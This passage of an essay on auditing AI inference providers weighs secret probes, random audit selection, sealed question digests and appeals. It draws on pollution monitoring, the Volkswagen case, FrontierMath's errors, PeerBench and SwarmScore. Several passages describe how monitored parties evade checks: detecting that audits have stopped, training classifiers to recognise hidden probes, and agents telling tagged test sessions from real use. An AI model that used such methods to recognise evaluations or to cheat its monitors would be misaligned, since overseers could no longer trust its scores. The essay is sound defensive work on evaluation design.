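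Local agencies that run their own monitors can also simply switch them off when pollution is high. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A provider does much the same when it lets suspected probes time out.

Schools can influence who sits an exam even when it is too late to make weak pupils strong. Figlio's *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2005) examined 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two pupils who both had test scores from the previous year. Schools punished the weaker pupil more harshly on average throughout the year, but the difference grew substantially during the testing period, and only in year groups due to take the test. An evaluator that looked only at the exam results could have mistaken a change in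 who was tested for better teaching.

### Surprise visits and disguised visitors

Frequent checks can also teach people how to evade them. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak studied vendors in Chile who sold fish illegally. According to Banerjee and colleagues' summary, the vendors learned to disguise their sales from inspectors, particularly where enforcement was intense. More frequent inspections are little use if inspectors cannot recognise an illegal sale. An AI evaluator faces the same problem if each audit shows the provider another example of a probe.

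Inspectors can make this learning harder by disguising themselves. *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports earlier experiments with several reforms, including decoy visits by people posing as members of the public. Only the decoy visits and a training programme had robust effects. The other reforms would have reduced the autonomy of middle managers and were poorly implemented, so the comparison is better evidence of which reforms a police force will carry out than of how much better decoys are than open inspections.

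Unannounced inspections don't always find more problems than announced ones. Ehlers and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned Danish hospitals to inspections with or without notice and found no significant difference in how much non-compliance the inspectors detected. One possible explanation is that a hospital can tidy its corridors before a visit but can't quickly replace its equipment, retrain its staff or rewrite years of patient records. Removing notice won't change the result much if the notice was too short for people to change what the inspectors measure.

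### What this means for AI providers

The value of surprise depends first on how easily someone can get around a predictable check. A factory has to slow down or reschedule its work on monitored days, and a drunk driver has to take a less convenient road to avoid a known checkpoint. A provider that already runs both models only has to send the request to a different one, which takes milliseconds and costs 0.8 cents in the running example. Predictable checks are therefore likely to fail even worse with AI providers than they did with polluters, although nobody has run a comparable trial on AI providers.

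The effect of unpredictable checks also depends on how quickly people learn the pattern. With two rotating checkpoints a week, police checked each road in Rajasthan only twice every three weeks on average, so a driver could take weeks to notice a pattern. A provider sees every request and can learn much faster. Suppose a gateway has been checking one delivered job in a thousand, with a 90 percent chance that each check detects a substitution, and then secretly stops. If the provider then substitutes the small model on about 3,300 jobs and none fails a check, it can be 95 percent confident that the checks have stopped. At 400,000 substitutions a day, that takes 12 minutes, plus however long the gateway normally needs to reach a verdict. The lasting effect that Banerjee and colleagues found after their campaign may therefore fade much sooner with AI providers.

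A large penalty makes this experiment expensive, because if the gateway is still checking, the provider has a 95 percent chance of being caught during those 3,300 jobs. The provider might risk a few dollars to learn whether the checks have stopped, but probably not a week's income.

A provider can eventually learn a secret audit rate or a private collection of probes, because these stay the same from one check to the next, but it can't predict the next random draw from earlier ones. Rajasthan's drivers could work out that the police used three roads and still not know which one to avoid that night. Late selection goes further, because the provider has to finish the job before anyone knows whether it will be checked. The gateway could even tell the provider the audit rate without making any particular job safer to cheat on.

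Unpredictable checks don't help if the provider can't comply. A worker whose graphics card has too little memory for the advertised model can only cheat until it is caught, leave the network or advertise a smaller model. The gateway should therefore test whether a new worker can run the model before relying on penalties. It can announce this test in advance, because notice won't help a worker without the necessary hardware unless it rents a better machine for the day or forwards the work to someone else. The gateway still needs unpredictable checks afterwards, because an announced test doesn't give the worker a reason to keep running the model for customers.

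## What to publish, what to withhold and when

The evaluator has to decide separately for each part of a test whether to publish it, and when. Publishing how often a gateway checks finished jobs doesn't show a provider which job a later random draw will pick, but publishing the wording of next week's probes makes them useless.

Providers have a strong claim to know the rules, because they can't meet a standard they haven't seen or contest a verdict without knowing what they did wrong. Customers and researchers need enough detail to repeat the measurement. If only one organisation holds the questions, answers and scoring program, it can make mistakes for years, go easy on a business partner or punish a critic, and no outsider can prove it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects to privately owned benchmarks because the owner alone controls access, updates and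 scoring.

Publishing the rules also helps dishonest providers. Volkswagen's software could recognise the emissions test because regulators had published its speed profile. A week after accusing the company, the EPA announced extra tests and refused to describe them. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," said Chris Grundler, who ran its transport and air quality office (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*). "They don't need to know." An AI provider can exploit a disclosure much faster than a carmaker, because it can add a published prompt to its filter in minutes. Evaluators can still publish something they have withheld for too long, but they can't undo a premature disclosure.

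### The errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how errors can persist when a benchmark is kept secret. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the benchmark's very difficult mathematics problems private so that AI developers can't train on them. On 12 June 2026, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which only 12 are public.

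Earlier estimates of the error rate had been far lower. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) assumed 10 percent to be cautious, citing an estimate of 7 percent at the original release and known uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems. It estimated that the models of the time would solve less than 70 percent of the problems however often they tried, and concluded that, allowing for errors, about 20 percent were probably beyond them. Errors in 42 percent of the problems could have accounted for all those that seemed out of reach. The extent of the errors emerged in May 2026, when an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

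Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors in FrontierMath "small but critical" and reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar. The errors therefore badly misled people who used FrontierMath to judge how much mathematics models could do, but not those who used it to compare models. Such errors would do more harm in a provider test with a fixed pass mark, because honest providers could fail it.

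Publishing the problems would have let more people look for mistakes, though it wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone did. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes a cleaned version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version. GSM8K had been public since 2021, but the cleaned version didn't appear until 2025.

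Having an outsider inspect 50 problems drawn at random from the original 350 would have been better for FrontierMath than publishing all the problems or keeping them all secret. The inspector would probably have found errors in about 21, whereas the first estimate implied three or four. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so the inspection might have taken a few weeks of expert time.

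### What each disclosure gives away

The two claims conflict much less once the evaluator considers the parts of a test separately.

| Part | What a cheat gains by knowing it | What secrecy costs | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Very little | Honest providers fail by accident | Before the test |
| Method | Clues to what probes look like | Nobody can criticise or repeat the test | Before, without live examples |
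| Audit rate | Whether cheating pays | Nobody notices if checks stop | Before, if penalties are large enough |
| Selection rule | Nothing, if a later random value decides | The evaluator can play favourites | Before |
| Random draw | Which jobs to do honestly | Nobody can confirm the selection | After delivery |
| Judge | Ways to please it without doing the work | Wrong verdicts survive | Error rates before, identity afterwards |
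| Test items | Stored answers and a filter | Faulty questions survive | After retirement |
| Timing | When to behave | Maintenance can look like cheating | Afterwards |

The standard should cover everything that could make an honest provider fail, such as the permitted arithmetic precision, limits on answer length and any instructions added to requests. It should also be dated. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, set its decision rule on 10 July 2026, before running any model. It raised the threshold to 95 percent on 7 September, after results were known. Readers can take this change into account because the paper discloses it, whereas nobody outside would have known about it if the threshold had been secret.

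Publishing a pass mark can still leave providers little room to cheat without failing. In the earlier example of 332 checks with a false-flag rate of 0.5 percent, a provider fails if it is flagged five or more times. Suppose the gateway checks delivered jobs and detects 90 percent of substitutions. A provider that knows the pass mark and wants a 95 percent chance of passing can then substitute on only about one job in a thousand. In the running example, this saves it 8 dollars a day instead of 3,200.

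If the penalty is too small to deter cheating, the provider can work this out from the announced audit rate, although it could soon find out by experiment.

How much an evaluator should publish about its judge depends on how the judge works. If a language model grades the replies, a provider that knows which model it is could generate several cheap answers and send the one that model would score highest. If the gateway instead compares each reply with a trusted copy of the advertised model, the surest way to pass is to run that model. An evaluator that keeps its judge secret can still publish the judge's error rate on replies that people have already graded, and can name the judge after the test.

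Keeping the timing secret can be unfair to a provider that is repairing its servers when a test arrives. The evaluator can let providers announce a few hours of maintenance in advance and exclude those hours. It needs to limit them, because otherwise a provider could declare maintenance whenever it suspected a test, much as some American agencies seem to have switched off pollution monitors on days with high pollution.

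*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that transparency should apply mainly to procedures, governance, credentials and validity testing, and not necessarily to questions still in use. It proposes that organisations relying on a benchmark to show regulatory compliance should disclose how its difficulty varies, who wrote the hardest questions and how much they earned, and when it was last substantially updated, none of which would help a provider recognise a probe.

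### Everything public except the key

Cryptographers aim to design systems that stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about them except the key. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set it out in 1883. Designers can publish their methods because the key is random, so knowing how the system works doesn't help anyone guess the key. If the key leaks, they can replace it and keep the rest of the system.

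Late selection fits this principle almost perfectly. Its only key is the beacon's next value, which nobody has to guard because it doesn't exist yet.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, applies the same idea to test questions. It withholds only the live questions, their reference meanings and their scoring notes. It publishes the method, the results and some example questions, including ten to twenty grammar questions per language that were never in the live test. Readers can see what the questions look like, and another team could write a comparable set.

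Publishing some example questions and withholding the rest works well when the aim is to stop developers from memorising the answers. With hidden probes, however, showing what the questions look like may be enough to spoil them. Unlike random keys, probes from one author tend to share subjects, lengths and phrasing, so a provider could use the published examples to train a classifier that recognises live probes it has never seen. The evaluator therefore needs to keep the style of the probes secret too. Replacing that style takes a lot of work, because the evaluator has to write and check new kinds of question.

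Before publishing example probes, an evaluator can estimate how much they would help a provider recognise others by training its own blind classifier with and without the examples and comparing the recognition rates. If the rate rose from 20 to 50 percent, the evaluator would need 66 probes instead of 41 to have a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its jobs. Running the extra probes may be worthwhile to let the public see what the evaluator does. If the rate rose to 90 percent, it would need 332 probes, and publishing a written description of them instead of examples would be wiser.

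### Sealing the questions and opening them later

An evaluator can also delay publishing its questions without asking for blind trust. It can publish a digest of the questions before the test, then the questions themselves once it has retired them.

Cruz and Aji propose an occasional contest for language models with "surprise in content, predictability in rules". Contestants would know the permitted input length, the time per question and the scoring rules, but they would not know even the type of task. They would submit their models before seeing any of the tasks. The organisers would publish a cryptographic hash of the encrypted tasks, run every model on the same software, and then release the tasks and the scoring program.

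Without a digest, outsiders have to trust that sealed questions stayed the same. *AusClinBench* publishes 30 questions and withholds 112, and it acknowledges that it hasn't published a digest of the withheld ones. Models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions, so there is no obvious sign that they had memorised them, but those questions may simply be harder. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) warns that such comparisons must allow for differences in difficulty and content. It also suggests releasing questions after a fixed embargo, such as one round of evaluation, and giving verified researchers access to material that can't be public.

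A digest shows that the questions haven't changed, but not that they were sound. If Epoch AI had published a digest of FrontierMath, it would have committed Epoch AI to the faulty problems along with the sound ones. An evaluator could also prepare several sets of questions, publish a digest of each, and later reveal only the set that produced the results it preferred. Companies have done something similar with models. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that providers tested up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) before releasing the one with the best score. The evaluator should therefore list all its digests in a public log and account for each one.

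A separate digest for each question is also worth publishing, because it lets the evaluator open one disputed question to a reviewer and keep the rest sealed.

Organisers sometimes discover halfway through a test that a sealed question is wrong. Cruz and Aji propose that they disclose the fault, correct it and rerun every model. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle a queue of proposed changes to software, treats any change to its sealed material as a new version and repeats the affected checks. A gateway can't retest a service as it was last month, so it should drop the faulty probe for every provider and publish the scores with and without it.

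*BulkPR-Bench* also uses a randomness beacon to set the order in which the changes arrive. A gateway could assign probes to providers the same way and prove at the end that it hadn't deliberately given the hard ones to a particular provider. For live probes, the assignment must combine the beacon's value with a secret random string that the gateway has committed to. Otherwise, providers could calculate the assignment themselves.

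### The EPA, PeerBench and SwarmScore

The EPA kept very little secret after the Volkswagen case. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) told manufacturers that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. He cited the regulation that allowed this and warned that certification might take longer. Carmakers therefore knew the emission limits, the legal basis and that more tests were coming, but not which driving cycles or conditions the agency would use.

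The restriction to normal use protected honest carmakers, since the agency couldn't fail a car for how it behaved in an absurd situation. An AI evaluator could similarly promise to send only requests that a customer might plausibly send under the provider's published terms.

The agency credits the programme with uncovering defeat devices in Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels and in about 101,000 Fiat Chrysler vehicles. According to the EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations*, the agency initially found at least eight undisclosed software features in the Fiat Chrysler vehicles. Fiat Chrysler settled the allegations in 2019 with a civil penalty of 305 million dollars. The agency is reporting its own success, but the vehicles were already on sale, so the standard tests hadn't kept them off the market. The agency made its reasons public afterwards in a notice of violation and a court complaint.

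Wohnig and colleagues describe PeerBench, a prototype that withholds each test until it retires, then publishes the questions, replies, scores and reviews. Contributors write private tests and commit to them, and a server sends the tests to every registered model. At least three reviewers rate each test after seeing small random portions of it as images they can't copy.

This arrangement protects the tests from memorisation much better than from special-casing. PeerBench reaches each model through a registered endpoint with authenticated calls, so the developer knows who is sending the questions and could answer them with a better model. The developer also sees the questions during the first test. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a later model from the same developer may have trained on them, and treat its early scores as preliminary until those tests are retired.

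SwarmScore is a reputation system for AI agents that take paid work on a marketplace. In *SwarmScore-Canary*, Stone (2026) proposes adding a safety score that measures how often an agent refuses harmful requests. Stone's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. It expires in March 2027 unless somebody updates it.

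Stone would publish the scoring formula and the level of activity at which testing starts. Every quarter, the marketplace would also publish the overall distribution of scores, the pass rates by category and the numbers of tests and appeals. It would never publish the prompts or name the language models that judge difficult replies, and it would change those models quarterly.

The published formula exposes a mistake in the draft's example. An agent takes twelve tests and earns 9.0 points. Stone gives the maximum as 12.0, for a score of 75. But the formula gives less weight to less serious tests, so the maximum is 10.1 and the score should be 89. The marketplace's top tier requires at least 80, so the error could keep a qualified agent out. Any reader can find this mistake by redoing the arithmetic, whereas a similar mistake in a secret prompt could go unnoticed for a long time.

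The prompts are less secret than they look, because operators can read them in their agents' logs and the marketplace retires only the most-used tenth each month. A sample record in the draft shows 18 tests in 90 days and a library that covers 52 attacks. If each attack were a single prompt, the library stayed the same during that time, and the marketplace drew 18 prompts at random for each operator, five operators who compared logs would have seen about 88 percent of the library.

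Agents may also be able to tell when they are being tested, because safety tests run in separate sessions that the marketplace pays for and permanently tags as tests. Stone makes the tests more realistic with three to five earlier turns of conversation and ordinary time limits, but doesn't explain how to hide the tag or the source of the payment from operators. Separate sessions do protect paying customers, who might otherwise receive the results of a harmful prompt. Stone accepts that the scores don't guarantee how an agent will behave with customers, and plans to let operators opt in to tests during ordinary sessions.

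### Inspectors and appeals

An inspector can stand in for the public while the questions are secret, provided the inspector is independent and has no reason to keep quiet. PeerBench's reviewers do have such a reason, because they can see one another's ratings and their reputation depends on how closely they agree with the consensus. A reviewer who alone notices an error would do better to say nothing. Having reviewers commit to their ratings before seeing anyone else's would remove some of this pressure, though they would still benefit from guessing what the others thought.

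SwarmScore's inspectors have closer ties to the companies under test. Its advisory board would have two or three academic researchers and two or three agent operators, and decisions would need three of five votes. Operators could therefore hold a majority on the board that reviews the prompts used to test their own agents. The marketplace would never publish the members' names, so customers couldn't check for conflicts of interest. A safer design would keep anyone with an agent under test away from live prompts and publish the inspectors' names.

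Under Stone's proposal, an operator has seven days to dispute a verdict, and an expert reviews it within a day. The disputed test doesn't count towards the score in the meantime. People must review the case and notify the operator in writing before any public penalty. An agent with a score below 60 gets feedback by category and 30 days to improve before the marketplace makes it less visible.

Category-level feedback protects the prompts, but it may be too vague for a provider that disputes a particular verdict. A gateway can show that provider the request, its signed reply and the reason for the failure. The request is already in the provider's logs, so the provider learns only that it was a probe. The gateway then has to retire that probe, and it should watch for providers that appeal every verdict to collect labelled examples. A late draw avoids this problem because the disputed job came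 from an ordinary customer.

### Consent and money

A gateway can get consent for secret tests by including them in its contract. Stone drafts a term stating that all agents above the activity threshold are subject to periodic safety tests, and would also tell buyers about the programme. A provider that agrees to such a term knows that tests will happen but not when, as carmakers did after the EPA's letter. The term should also limit what the evaluator may ask for. SwarmScore's rules, for example, exclude prompts that ask an agent to reveal users' personal data.

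An outside evaluator usually has no such contract. If it breaks the provider's ordinary terms, it could lose access and face a legal claim, and the provider could use the breach to discredit an accurate result. The evaluator should get legal advice before testing, unless customers send the probes for it.

Evaluators face a different problem when they are paid by the companies they test. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. An outside inspector would therefore have needed consent from one of the ranked companies to see the problems.

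Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the funding. Fortune (2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI later said that it had needed permission for a public announcement, but could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had not seen the held-out set, whereas Epoch AI said that OpenAI would receive the set's questions without the solutions. OpenAI's competitors had no way to check whether it had trained on the problems, though none of this shows that it did.

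An evaluator should publish who pays it, who owns the questions and who has seen them. It should refuse any contract that lets a company under test veto a result or an inspection, and its income shouldn't depend on the verdict. Wohnig and colleagues suggest rewarding honest participants partly with collateral taken from dishonest ones, which gives the honest ones a small stake in finding misconduct. SwarmScore would allow one free appeal per quarter and charge 50 dollars for each additional one. A fee can discourage frivolous appeals, but the evaluator should refund it when the provider wins.

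### One quarter of a provider test

Suppose a gateway tests its providers for 13 weeks with 600 probes from twelve templates, and also checks one delivered job in a thousand. It could publish the details in this order:

| When | What the gateway publishes | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Standard, pass marks, penalties, audit rate, selection rule, appeals procedure, and digests of the probes, the schedule and the judge's version | Probes, accounts, schedule, judge |
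| One week before | Inspector's report on 60 probes | The probes themselves |
| Weeks 1 to 13 | Random draws for delivered jobs, each after the providers have committed to their results | Which live requests are probes |
| Week 14 | Nothing; each provider receives its own provisional result and the evidence | Other providers' results |
| Weeks 14 and 15 | Number of appeals | Disputed probes, which an independent reviewer opens |
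| Week 16 | Final results, corrections, the judge's identity, and 400 probes from eight retired templates | Accounts, and 200 probes from four templates |

The gateway publishes the digests before a beacon picks the 60 probes the inspector will check, so the gateway can't correct only those 60. If the inspector finds three or more faulty probes, the gateway reviews the whole set and publishes new digests. If 42 percent of the probes in a set had errors, the inspector's sample would contain about 25 faulty ones. A set with errors in 10 percent of its probes would pass about one time in twenty.

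The 200 probes that stay private let the gateway compare one quarter with the next. The gateway should publish them a quarter later so that outsiders can check everything. The 400 it releases in week 16 will help providers recognise similar probes and find the accounts that sent them. The gateway therefore needs eight new templates and different accounts for the next quarter, and should rerun its blind classifier with the released probes in the training data.

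Serious cases can't always wait until week 16. If the gateway suspends a provider in week 4, after a repeat test and a review, it should immediately give its reasons and hear any appeal. It can still publish the evidence with everything else at the end of the quarter.
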